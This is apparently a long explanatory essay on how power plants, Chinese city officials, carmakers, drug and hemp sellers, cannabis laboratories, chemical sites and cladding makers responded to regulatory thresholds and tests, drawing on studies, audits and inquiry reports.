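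China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for existing coal power plants in July 2014. The limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas for plants in designated "key regions", such as the area around Beijing, and 200 for most plants elsewhere. The plants measured their own emissions with instruments in their chimneys and sent the readings to the government.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, compared the plants' chimney readings with sulphur dioxide levels from a NASA satellite. The chimney readings fell by about 14 percent when the new limits took effect. In the key regions, where the limits were strictest, the plants reported a fall that did not appear in the satellite data. Elsewhere, the satellite data broadly supported the plants' figures.

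This pattern suggests that plants adjusted their reports where real compliance was most expensive. It doesn't prove that any particular plant lied, because satellites measure sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, including factories and household stoves. As with the French firms' headcounts that researchers rebuilt from payroll records, the comparison is useful because the plants didn't control the second measurement.

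### Blue-sky days

Chinese cities also reported their own air quality. From 2000 the government published a daily air pollution index for major cities and counted a day with an index of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day". The number of such days affected how the central government assessed a city's officials. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in an earlier version of *Effortless Perfection*, give the scoring formula that applied from 2006 to 2010. In an annual environmental assessment, a city with automatic monitoring equipment received

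20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

points for air quality, where p is the share of blue-sky days in the year. A city with less than 30 percent got nothing, and one with 85 percent or more got the full 20 points. Between those values, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. An index of 101 earned no more than an index of 300.

In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to a count by the American consultant Steven Andrews that was reported in Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) tested for this pattern in daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010, and found a suspicious gap in about half of them. The data included concentrations behind the index that the government had not published.

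Ghanem and Zhang's test separates real changes in pollution from changes in reporting more cleanly than the usual bunching estimate does. A city that expects a bad day can ban cars or close factories, which they don't count as manipulation. These measures produce more days below the cut-off, but officials can't control the wind, so they can't bring pollution to just under the limit. The distribution of readings should therefore still pass smoothly through the cut-off. A sudden drop exactly there suggests that somebody changed readings after seeing them. This inference assumes that officials have only rough control over air pollution.

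The gaps appeared in data for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the main reason days failed to qualify in most cities. There were none in the data for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which is consistent with officials altering only the figures that decided whether a day qualified. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities on days with similar weather, and found that anomalies were more likely when the wind was weak and visibility was good, so residents had little reason to doubt a reading just under the limit.

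Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found a similar gap in 37 large cities. The gap was larger after 2003, when a national award for model cities began requiring a minimum share of blue-sky days. They also found that the index tracked visibility and satellite measurements of haze, so the reported figures were still informative about air quality.

The manipulation looks small when measured in days. *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) estimated that cities had altered the figures on about 3.1 percent of their blue-sky days, or 8.5 days a year. The published version, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (2020), put the share for Beijing at between 4 and 16.8 percent, depending on the year. These estimates cover only days when the true figure was slightly above the cut-off, so they would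 miss a city that lowered every reading by a fifth.

### Monitors that bypass the city

Starting in 2012, the Chinese government switched cities in stages to automatic stations that sent pollution readings directly to the central government, so cities no longer controlled the data. Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the reported figures just before and just after each switch, in 654 comparisons. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution can't have risen that much in each city just as its new system started, so the old figures must have been about a quarter lower than they should have been.

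This is much more than the gap at 100 suggested. The two results measure different things in different years, but they are consistent if officials lowered readings across the whole range as well as near the cut-off. The bunching method can't detect a uniform reduction, which leaves no spike. Some of the increase may also come from differences between the old and new instruments, which an analysis of the switch can't easily separate from lying.

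Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection because they believed official figures that understated pollution.

Automatic equipment alone does not explain the improvement. The scoring formula for 2006 to 2010 already applied to cities with automatic monitoring, and the power plants had automatic instruments in their chimneys. In both cases, the people judged by the readings had access to them before the government did. The new system removed that early access. Officials could still interfere with the air reaching the instruments. In 2016, some in Xi'an blocked the intakes of monitoring stations with cotton, so the instruments correctly measured filtered air. A court later convicted those officials.

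### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Volkswagen did something similar with cars. A carmaker can't sell a diesel model in the United States unless the model meets a limit on nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation.

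Volkswagen's laboratory figures were accurate, and anyone who repeated the test would have got the same result. An audit of its test records would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was that the test did not represent normal driving. When a Chinese city changed a reading of 104 to 99, by contrast, an auditor could have found the change by looking at the original reading. Fire tests of building products have the same weakness as the emissions test if the sample differs from what builders install. Discovering this kind of problem takes a different test, preferably one that the manufacturer can't predict.

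The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so.

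The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall in December 2014. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the university's results came out. By then, the regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

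Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016 it agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it to buy back cars and compensate owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. US courts sent two of its employees to prison, and German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

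Most unrepresentative tests involve no such fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) that new European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Much of this gap came from choices the procedure left to carmakers, such as how to prepare the test car. Carmakers reported their test results truthfully, and most broke no rule, but the results became a less accurate measure of fuel use on the road.

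The law distinguishes preparing well for a test from designing a product that behaves differently outside it. US rules prohibit "defeat devices", features that weaken emission controls in normal driving conditions, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Some carmakers relied on a similar exception in European law to reduce exhaust treatment in cold or hot weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against software that allowed full exhaust treatment only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, because much of Europe is colder than 15 degrees for most of the year.

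Since September 2017, the European Union has also required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable instruments on board. At first they could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The road test covers only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can still design for those conditions. But traffic and weather differ on every drive, which makes the test much harder for software to recognise.

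## Medicines and hemp at drug-control limits

US drug control depends mostly on a judgement about how likely people are to abuse a product, unlike the limits on carmakers and power plants, which apply to quantities an instrument can measure. The company that sells the product often supplies much of the evidence for that judgement. For a few substances, Congress has also written a numerical limit into the law, and sellers have designed products to stay within it.

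### What a stricter schedule costs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their potential for abuse, their medical use and the dependence they can cause. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedules II to V cover medicines, with lighter rules at each step. Most medicines are not in any schedule.

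The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides which schedule a drug belongs in. It first asks the health department for a scientific evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares. Both agencies work through eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology and its history of abuse. The DEA may not consider economic costs, as it told objectors in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014). A company that wants a lighter schedule therefore has to persuade the agencies that its drug is less prone to abuse. It also gets to make its case first, because an application to sell a new drug with abuse potential must include abuse studies and a proposed schedule.

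The difference between Schedules III and II shows what is at stake:

| | Schedule III | Schedule II |
|---|---|---|
| Refills | Allowed, and the doctor can authorise them verbally | None |
| Storage at manufacturers and distributors | Cage | Vault |
| Transfers between firms | Ordinary invoice | DEA order form |
| Production of the finished medicine | No quota | Quota from the DEA |

When the DEA moved hydrocodone mixtures from Schedule III to Schedule II, it expected only the storage rules to cost firms much. It estimated that 55 of about 366,000 affected small businesses would spend more than 1 percent of their revenue on compliance. Lost sales can matter more than compliance costs, because patients need a new prescription each time their tablets run out, and doctors may prefer a drug that is easier to prescribe.

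The evidence on how firms respond to drug scheduling is mostly case histories. Schedules are categories, so there is usually no numerical scale on which to look for bunching, and each drug has its own chemistry and market. The cases of hydrocodone, tramadol and hemp show what companies did, but not how common such behaviour is.

### Hydrocodone in mixtures

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that the DEA considers about as prone to abuse as oxycodone. Congress put it in Schedule II from the start but made an exception for mixtures. A tablet belonged in Schedule III if it contained at most 15 milligrams of hydrocodone together with a therapeutic amount of a non-narcotic drug, usually acetaminophen (paracetamol). Syrups had a similar limit of 300 milligrams per 100 millilitres.

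According to the DEA, every hydrocodone medicine on the US market qualified for this exception until March 2014, when a company launched Zohydro ER, a slow-release product with no second ingredient. Oxycodone was in Schedule II with or without another ingredient, and companies sold it both ways. This suggests that the lighter schedule for hydrocodone mixtures influenced which hydrocodone products companies sold, although the comparison covers only two drugs, and acetaminophen also relieves pain, so there was a medical reason to include it.

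The 15-milligram limit seems to have mattered less than the second ingredient. One product the DEA uses as an example contains 325 milligrams of acetaminophen and 5 of hydrocodone, a third of the permitted dose. Firms had no need to make tablets close to the limit, because a doctor could prescribe more tablets. US production of hydrocodone mixtures rose from 15,359 kilograms in 1998 to 63,338 in 2012, and doctors wrote more than 137 million prescriptions for them in 2013.

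Removing the exception took ten years. After receiving a petition, the DEA asked the health department for an evaluation in 2004. The department recommended in 2008 that the mixtures stay in Schedule III, and the DEA asked again in 2009. In 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to hold a public meeting, where the agency's advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. The mixtures moved to Schedule II on 6 October 2014.

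Christopher Jones, Peter Lurie and Douglas Throckmorton used a national pharmacy database to compare the twelve months before and after that date. Prescriptions for hydrocodone mixtures fell by 22 percent and tablets by 16 percent, according to Walley (2016), who summarized their paper in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*. Prescribing was already declining before the change. Lurie told an FDA interviewer that, after allowing for that trend, prescriptions fell by 17 percent, or 21 million in a year, and tablets by 13 percent.

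The new schedule probably caused the drop. The drop came in the month of the change, and The Hospitalist reported that 74 percent of it was in refills, which Schedule II forbids. The number of tablets fell by less than the number of prescriptions, so doctors may have written larger prescriptions to save patients a return visit.

Some patients moved to other opioids. Lurie estimated that total opioid prescriptions fell by 14 million, again after allowing for the trend, so other opioids replaced about a third of the missing hydrocodone prescriptions but only about a sixth of the missing tablets. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices Among Older Breast Cancer* reports that the share of older breast cancer patients using hydrocodone fell from about 55 to 40 percent, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 percent, with tramadol gaining the most.

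This gives a rough idea of what the lighter schedule had been worth to sellers, about a sixth of their prescriptions. It doesn't show whether fewer people became addicted or more went without pain relief, and Lurie said his paper examined neither.

### Tramadol and the company's own surveillance

Tramadol, a weaker opioid, had been sold in Germany since 1977. Ortho-McNeil, part of Johnson & Johnson, brought it to the United States in 1995 under the name Ultram. It was not scheduled as a controlled substance, so doctors could prescribe it under the same rules as a cholesterol pill.

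The FDA relied largely on studies of injected tramadol, in which the drug had seemed about a tenth as potent as morphine, and on reports of very little abuse in Europe. But people take tramadol as a tablet, and the liver converts it into M1, a substance that acts on opioid receptors much more strongly than tramadol itself. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had given high oral doses to people who abused opioids and found effects similar to those of high-dose oxycodone, but they never published the study. *No Needle, but the Damage was Done* (2013), a doctor's blog post, quotes this history from the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reporter John Fauber.

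The injection studies may have been accurate, but they tested a route that few patients used, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results did not reflect how its cars ran on the road. But there is no sign that this company chose the route to get a low result.

The FDA's advisers recommended leaving tramadol unscheduled on condition that an independent committee watch for abuse. Theodore Cicero, who chaired the committee, said the FDA and the company both saw the arrangement as an experiment, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol*. The committee was thorough in some ways, recruiting 150 informants who ran drug treatment programmes, following online discussions among drug users and tracking sales down to the postcode.

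By late 1996 the committee had counted 75 cases of tramadol abuse, or about 1.5 per 100,000 patients. Thirteen of the cases were in Atlanta, and twelve of those patients had a known history of opiate abuse. Their doctors had given them tramadol as a supposedly non-addictive alternative. The committee reminded the local sales staff to tell doctors that the drug had "low abuse, not no abuse potential", and reports from Atlanta then fell sharply.

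The rate of 1.5 per 100,000 depends on how many cases somebody noticed and reported. When Ortho-McNeil (1996) wrote to doctors that March, five million patients had taken the drug and the company had received 115 unprompted reports of abuse, dependence, withdrawal or deliberate overdose, which is 2.3 per 100,000 under a broader definition. *What is the addiction risk associated with tramadol?* (2005) gives 454 case reports over three years of the programme, which drew on 255 addiction specialists and on voluntary reports. Dividing reported cases by everyone who ever took the drug gives a low figure even if many cases go unreported.

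The committee dissolved in December 2005 without recommending that the government schedule tramadol. The DEA's fact sheet *Tramadol* (2008) describes opioid activity as the main part of the drug's effect, in contrast to the company's early claim that it had only very weak narcotic effects. Prescriptions rose from 25 million in 2008 to nearly 40 million in 2012. The DEA put tramadol in Schedule IV in 2014, and the consumer group Public Citizen later petitioned the government to move it to Schedule II.

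The evidence that this was a strategy is more limited than the story suggests. Sidney Schnoll, a former committee member, said in a 2009 interview that keeping the drug unscheduled was part of the marketing plan from early on. Equally good painkillers were already available more cheaply, so the drug would have struggled to compete as a controlled substance. His account is good evidence that the company wanted the drug unscheduled and why, but it is one outsider's recollection fourteen years after the launch, not a company document.

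According to Schnoll, Ortho-McNeil spent about $15 million a year on the programme and paid the committee's members consulting fees. Critics inferred that the money influenced the committee's conclusions. Andrew Kolodny, an addiction specialist who favours tighter opioid controls, said there was nothing independent about the group. Their suspicion is reasonable, but nobody quoted in these accounts points to a case that the committee hid or a finding that it changed.

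The blog post goes further and calls the Johns Hopkins study suppressed. The study was unpublished, so doctors couldn't read it, but Ortho-McNeil said it had given the results to the FDA, and Fauber reported that the agency had them. If so, the FDA had the unfavourable results when it made its decision, and the problem was as much how it weighed the evidence as what the company disclosed.

The low abuse figures may also have been partly accurate for the United States but misleading about the drug itself. Cicero reported that heroin users in the north-east had tried tramadol and disliked it, but they had stronger drugs to choose from. *A Systematic Review of Laboratory Evidence for the Abuse Potential of Tramadol* notes that countries with many opioids on the market generally report little tramadol abuse, while countries that restrict other opioids and rely on tramadol often report a good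 deal. A drug's record in one market is a poor guide to how much people will abuse it when the alternatives change, as they did in the United States when hydrocodone moved to Schedule II.

### One form of THC out of several

Hemp and marijuana are the same plant species, *Cannabis sativa*. In 2018 Congress legalised hemp, which it defined as cannabis containing at most 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 THC is the main compound that makes people high. Cannabis above the limit remained marijuana, a Schedule I drug like heroin.

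The limit had two weaknesses. It counted only one intoxicating compound, and the plant contains others. One of them, delta-8 THC, occurs naturally in small amounts, but manufacturers can make it in bulk by chemically converting CBD, a non-intoxicating compound that legal hemp contains. Another compound, THCA, turns into delta-9 THC when someone heats it. The usual formula for the total is

total THC = delta-9 THC + 0.877 × THCA

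A hypothetical batch of dried flower with 0.2 percent delta-9 THC and 20 percent THCA meets the 0.3 percent limit on delta-9, but its total THC is about 17.7 percent, similar to the marijuana that licensed shops sell. The seller has changed only the feature that the rule measures, like the Chilean firms that put seats and windows in panel trucks. A rule on AI training compute would have the same weakness if it left out part of the computation.

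The second weakness was that the limit is a percentage, so a heavier product can contain more THC. Congress had written the definition for a crop, in which 0.3 percent is a trace amount, but in a 4-gram gummy it is 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC. Hemp gummies often contain 2.5 to 10 milligrams each, so many could meet the limit with ordinary delta-9 THC.

Whether such products were ever legal is disputed. Sellers relied on the law's wording, which covered "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids" of the plant and limited only delta-9 THC. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) says only that "some have interpreted" the law to allow them. Thirty-six state attorneys general called that interpretation "grievously mistaken" and accused companies of exploiting it, according to JD Supra's *The Federal Government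 Reopens*.

### What Congress changed

In November 2025 Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in a spending law. The 0.3 percent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA. A finished product may contain at most 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container, whatever it weighs. Compounds that the plant can't produce naturally no longer count as hemp, and neither do compounds that it can produce but that a manufacturer made outside the plant.

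Because the cap applies per container, producers can't meet it by adding weight. A drink with 10 milligrams of THC contains 25 times the limit, however much sugar or water is in it. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, estimates that more than 95 percent of hemp products fall outside the new definition, according to High Times' *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC* (2026). The group has an interest in a high figure, but the amount of THC in ordinary gummies and drinks supports the claim that most products do.

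All of this was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. In September Congress postponed most of it to 11 December, and the Senate rejected, by 61 votes to 32, an attempt to remove the delay, according to Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?* (2026). Only the exclusion of compounds the plant can't produce took effect on the original date. On 2 December the later deadline still stood, according to Thunder 1320's *Federal hemp restrictions set to take effect Dec. 11* (2026), while members of Congress were proposing longer delays and alternative rules.

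Chris Karazin, who runs a hemp company in North Carolina, told PerezUribe Guinassi (2026), in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun*, that hemp shops thought the November provision banned compounds based only on whether they can occur in the plant, not on how they were made. On that reading, delta-8 THC made from CBD stayed legal for another month, since the plant produces a little of it. Many businesses stopped selling two other compounds, HHC and THC-O, because their status was unclear or because the plant isn't known to make them.

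The new definition also depends on details that regulators have yet to supply. Congress told the FDA to publish, within 90 days, lists of the compounds that the plant produces and of those with effects like those of THC, plus more information on what counts as a container. The Congressional Research Service found no such list by late September 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. The law defines a container as the innermost packaging around the product, so a seller could in principle put 25 sachets of 0.4 milligrams each in one box. This would be an inconvenient way to sell a 10-milligram dose, but splitting has worked against other limits that apply to each unit separately.

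### Laboratories that the grower pays

Whether hemp meets a limit on THC content also depends on a laboratory's measurement. Growers need a low reading, so they have a reason to prefer laboratories that tend to give one. Federal rules require them to use laboratories registered with the DEA, but the US Department of Agriculture has again postponed enforcing this, in a notice covering the 2026 season, citing growers' need for guidance before planting.

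The best evidence on whether laboratories respond to such preferences comes from licensed marijuana, where growers want a high THC reading. Many shops in Nevada and Washington state wouldn't stock flower with less than 20 percent THC, a line with no legal or biological basis. Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, examined about 143,000 test results from Washington and 55,000 from Nevada. He used the McCrary test, which fits one smooth curve to the histogram below a line and another above it, and measures the jump between them at the line.

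Zoorob found more results just above 20 percent than just below it. The difference in logarithms was about 0.43 in Nevada and 0.17 in Washington, so Nevada had roughly 54 percent more results just above the line than just below it. The Washington data also identify the laboratories, and the state had suspended the licences of two large ones for testing irregularities.

| Washington laboratories | Jump at 20 percent, all growers | Jump, only growers who used both |
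|---|---|---|
| Largest laboratory | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Two suspended laboratories | 47 percent | 52 percent |

If growers had bred or selected plants to reach just over 20 percent, the largest laboratory should have recorded a jump too. It recorded almost none, even for growers who also used the suspended laboratories. The comparison covers the same growers but not necessarily the same batches. Zoorob acknowledges that some growers may have tampered with samples and stresses that the test can't prove misconduct. Still, differences between laboratories explain the pattern much better than differences between plants.

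Growers in both states choose their own laboratory. One laboratory executive said clients compared results across laboratories and openly chose on that basis. A laboratory that reports 19.6 percent can lose a customer to one that reports 20.1. Readings vary naturally from sample to sample, so it is hard to show that either figure is wrong.

This is evidence about laboratories whose customers have a stake in the result and can take their business elsewhere. It is not direct evidence of how companies respond to drug schedules, because this line is commercial and firms want to be above it. Pressure from customers would also push readings down at a limit where growers need a low number, though Zoorob's data do not include a test of that.

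Independent retests suggest that the inflation went beyond results near 20 percent. In *Evaluation of dispensaries’ cannabis flowers for accuracy of labeling of cannabinoids content*, which covers 107 products from Colorado, Oregon and California, the average THC on the labels was up to 30 percent higher than in the retests. In Canada, ten of 50 legal products contained less than 70 percent of the THC on the label, according to *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency*. Some THC breaks down in storage, which may explain part of the shortfall. The McCrary test, like the tests on Chinese air readings, would not detect inflation that raised all results equally.

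## Chemicals and building materials near a hazard class

A chemical plant can avoid a hazard rule by storing less of the chemical, which is close to what the regulator wants. Firms mostly responded to US rules on stored chemicals in this way. A company that makes wall panels can also avoid a rule by getting a better fire rating for the same panel, without making it any safer. Ratings obtained this way contributed to the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where 72 people died in June 2017.

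### Thresholds in pounds

The EPA's Risk Management Program aims to prevent accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. The program covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, each with its own threshold quantity, according to CRS's *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2009*. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for pure ammonia. A site that holds more than that in one process must work out how far the gas from a worst-case release could travel, run an accident-prevention programme and file a plan with the EPA. Neumann, Andrews and Shpall (2024) put the number of regulated sites at 11,740.

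The limit applies to the amount present at any one time, so a site can use any amount over a year if it keeps its stock below the limit. The contents of two tanks are counted together if the tanks are connected, or so close that one accident could involve both. Waterworks often buy chlorine in 2,000-pound containers. One container is not enough to bring a waterworks into the programme, but two stored side by side are.

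Ammonia dissolved in water counts under the rule only if the solution is at least 20 percent ammonia, and suppliers sell a 19 percent solution. A plant that switches to it from a 29 percent solution makes a spill much less dangerous, because the weaker solution gives off gas more slowly, but switching from 20 percent frees a plant from the rule with almost no gain in safety.

From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). It covered 322 chemicals, with thresholds that reflected what an attacker could do with them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, lists thresholds of 10,000 pounds for butane, which an attacker could set alight on site, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could turn into a weapon.

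A site that reached one of these quantities only had to fill in an online questionnaire. DHS used the answers to decide which sites were high-risk, and about 80 percent were not. The high-risk sites had to write security plans, check their staff and admit inspectors, and DHS could impose fines of up to $25,000 a day on those that disobeyed its orders. A company therefore had a modest reason to stay below the published quantity and a much stronger one to stay out of the high-risk group.

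### Sites that cut their stocks

Spaulding (2012), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of DHS that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their listed chemicals since the programme began, and that more than 900 others had cut their holdings enough to stop being high-risk. For comparison, DHS had at first classed about 7,800 sites as high-risk. By August 2013, more than 3,000 sites had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings, according to DHS's *Statement for the Record* (2013).

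These numbers are large for a programme that never ordered anyone to hold less. But the agency reported them itself, to the members of Congress who decided on its funding and renewal, and they don't show why each site acted. Some sites would have dropped a chemical anyway because they changed products or suppliers. CISA, the DHS agency that later ran the programme, lists the typical reasons for a change in high-risk status in its *CFATS Monthly Statistics*. They include the sale or closure of a site as well as smaller or less concentrated stocks.

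The EPA's programme has similar gaps. A site whose only regulated process falls below the threshold must leave the register within six months (EPA, *Updating RMP if substance no longer held*). On the EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013), the owner can tick that the site cut its stock below the threshold, stopped using regulated substances or closed, or can write in another reason. But many sites stop updating their plans instead of deregistering. The Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2020) concluded that the EPA's data couldn't show which of these had cut their stocks, which had closed and which were breaking the law.

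The register also cannot support a bunching estimate, because it lists only sites above the threshold. A researcher would see any shortfall there but not a spike below it.

### Where the hazard went

Suppose a cold store uses 160,000 pounds of ammonia a year, far more than a real one would, and a lorry fills its 40,000-pound tank four times a year. If the owner installs a 10,000-pound tank instead, the worst possible leak on the site falls by three quarters and deliveries rise to 16 a year. The same amount of ammonia travels by road, though somebody connects a hose four times as often. The smaller tank almost certainly makes the neighbours safer, since the worst leak is the one that could kill people far from the site, but it may not make the drivers safer.

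Replacing the chemical usually removes more of the danger. Many waterworks have switched from chlorine gas to bleach, which can't form a cloud that drifts for miles. Bleach is mostly water, so disinfection takes about ten times the weight, and the factories that make bleach still need chlorine. The switch therefore concentrates the hazard in fewer places, which is an improvement if those places are well run. Some plants had motives other than regulation. The main sewage works in Washington, DC, gave up its chlorine tank cars within weeks of the September 2001 attacks because its managers feared the cars would be attacked.

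Companies can also rely on stock held at another company's site. EHS Daily Advisor describes a court case about a rail transfer site in Othello, Washington, where a Florida manufacturer kept at least 400,000 pounds of trimethylamine, a flammable gas, within a few days' delivery of its customer. The dispute was over whether the site was a "stationary source", which the programme covers, or was holding chemicals in transit, which it exempts. Nothing in the account suggests that the companies chose this arrangement to keep the customer under a threshold. But the case shows that a small tank at the point of use can depend on a very large stock elsewhere, and DHS would count such a customer as a success in its totals.

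Rules based on a list of chemicals can miss hazards that aren't on it. In April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The depot had filed an EPA plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list. It was on the DHS list, but the depot had never sent DHS the questionnaire. DHS then compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 sites that might have failed to report, though GAO reports that this and similar checks found few new high-risk sites.

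Sites that did report often got the figures wrong. Sites with toxic gases had to calculate how far away a gas cloud could cause serious harm, using a free online tool, and DHS used that distance to judge the risk. GAO's *Chemical Security 20 Years after the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015) describes a site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia that reported a distance of less than a mile, when the correct distance was nearly three times as long. From a sample, GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of 6,400 such sites had misreported the distance. At least 1,200 of them had reported too short a distance, according to ISHN's *Thousands of chemical plants not complying*.

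If companies had been cheating on a large scale, nearly all of the errors should have been in that direction. The estimates don't establish that, so many of the errors were probably honest confusion. However, GAO points out that DHS did not check the distances for sites it had decided were not high-risk for a toxic release. Those were the only sites where a false figure could have succeeded in avoiding that classification. GAO told DHS to verify the distances and later recorded that DHS had done so.

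Congress let CFATS lapse on 28 July 2023. The lapse could have been a good test of how much the programme had reduced stocks, as abolishing a procurement cutoff was for bunching in Chile. If companies had held less only because of the rule, their stocks should have grown again, but the agency had lost the power to ask about them. In GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), officials said they could no longer identify high-risk sites and had not assessed the effects of the lapse. The old inspection data were no longer in a form the auditors could readily review.

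The EPA's 2024 revision of its Risk Management Program required some sites to study safer technologies and alternatives, so that the threshold wasn't the only source of pressure to reduce hazards. In February 2026 the agency proposed loosening the program's rules, but it had not finalised the change by August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

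### How a wall panel gets its class

European fire classes run from A1, for materials such as stone that hardly burn, down to F. To sort products in the middle of the range, a laboratory builds a corner from two pieces of the product, 1.5 metres high, and lights a 30-kilowatt gas burner at the bottom for about 20 minutes. It measures the heat that the product itself gives off and computes a fire growth rate:

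growth rate = the highest value of (heat output in watts ÷ seconds since the burner was lit)

A panel that is giving off 30,000 watts after 250 seconds scores 120 watts per second, if that is its highest value. The main limits are:

| Class | Growth rate, at most | Heat in the first ten minutes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| B | 120 W/s | 7.5 MJ |
| C | 250 W/s | 15 MJ |
| D | 750 W/s | no limit |
| E | not applicable: a small-flame test only | not applicable |

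A product's fire test result depends on how the laboratory mounts it, because joints, gaps and folded edges affect how it burns. Its fire class therefore applies to the product mounted in a particular way.

At the time, official guidance in England was stricter for buildings over 18 metres tall. Insulation in their outer walls had to be of limited combustibility, unless the builder relied on a large-scale test of the whole wall. In that test, BS 8414, a laboratory builds a complete section of wall more than eight metres high and burns a stack of timber in an opening at its base, to imitate a fire breaking out of a flat. Instruments record temperatures 2.5 and 5 metres above the opening. The wall fails if the temperature at the upper level rises by more than 600 degrees for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower level. A pass applies only to the exact combination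 of materials tested.

### What the sellers knew

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (September 2024) devotes a volume largely to how three companies tested and sold the products used on the tower. Arconic made the cladding panels, Reynobond 55 PE, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between thin aluminium sheets. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or, as on the tower, fold the edges to make shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on rails.

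Arconic's French arm tested the panel in both cassette and riveted forms in 2004. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* reports that the cassette burned ten times as quickly as the riveted panel and released seven times as much heat and three times as much smoke. The cassette was effectively impossible to classify, while the riveted panel reached class B. Arconic did not commission further tests at that point or withdraw the product, and its staff treated the bad result as a rogue one. When it applied for a British certificate, it supplied the riveted result but not the cassette result, and the certificate issued in 2008 did not distinguish between the two forms.

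Arconic's own staff did not go on believing that the bad test was a fluke, which would have been a reason to run it again. Claude Wehrle, a senior member of the technical team, gave colleagues increasingly blunt warnings as similar panels caught fire around the world, including an email to five senior managers in January 2016, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. NZ Herald quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that the company was determined to exploit "weak regulatory regimes" in countries including the UK.

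Celotex made most of the insulation. It wanted to sell a plastic foam board for tall buildings, but a wall containing the board failed the large-scale test in February 2014. A second wall passed in May, with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards placed around the temperature sensors. The laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), did not mention these boards in its report. The Inquiry called the report "materially incomplete and misleading" and BRE "complicit" in the deception, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. Celotex then advertised the foam board, under the new name RS5000, as acceptable above 18 metres. It explained only in the small print that the test applied to a whole wall system.

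As with Volkswagen's test-recognising software, the instruments worked but measured something different from what customers got. Anyone who took the test wall apart would have found the extra boards, but a builder with only the report could not have known about them.

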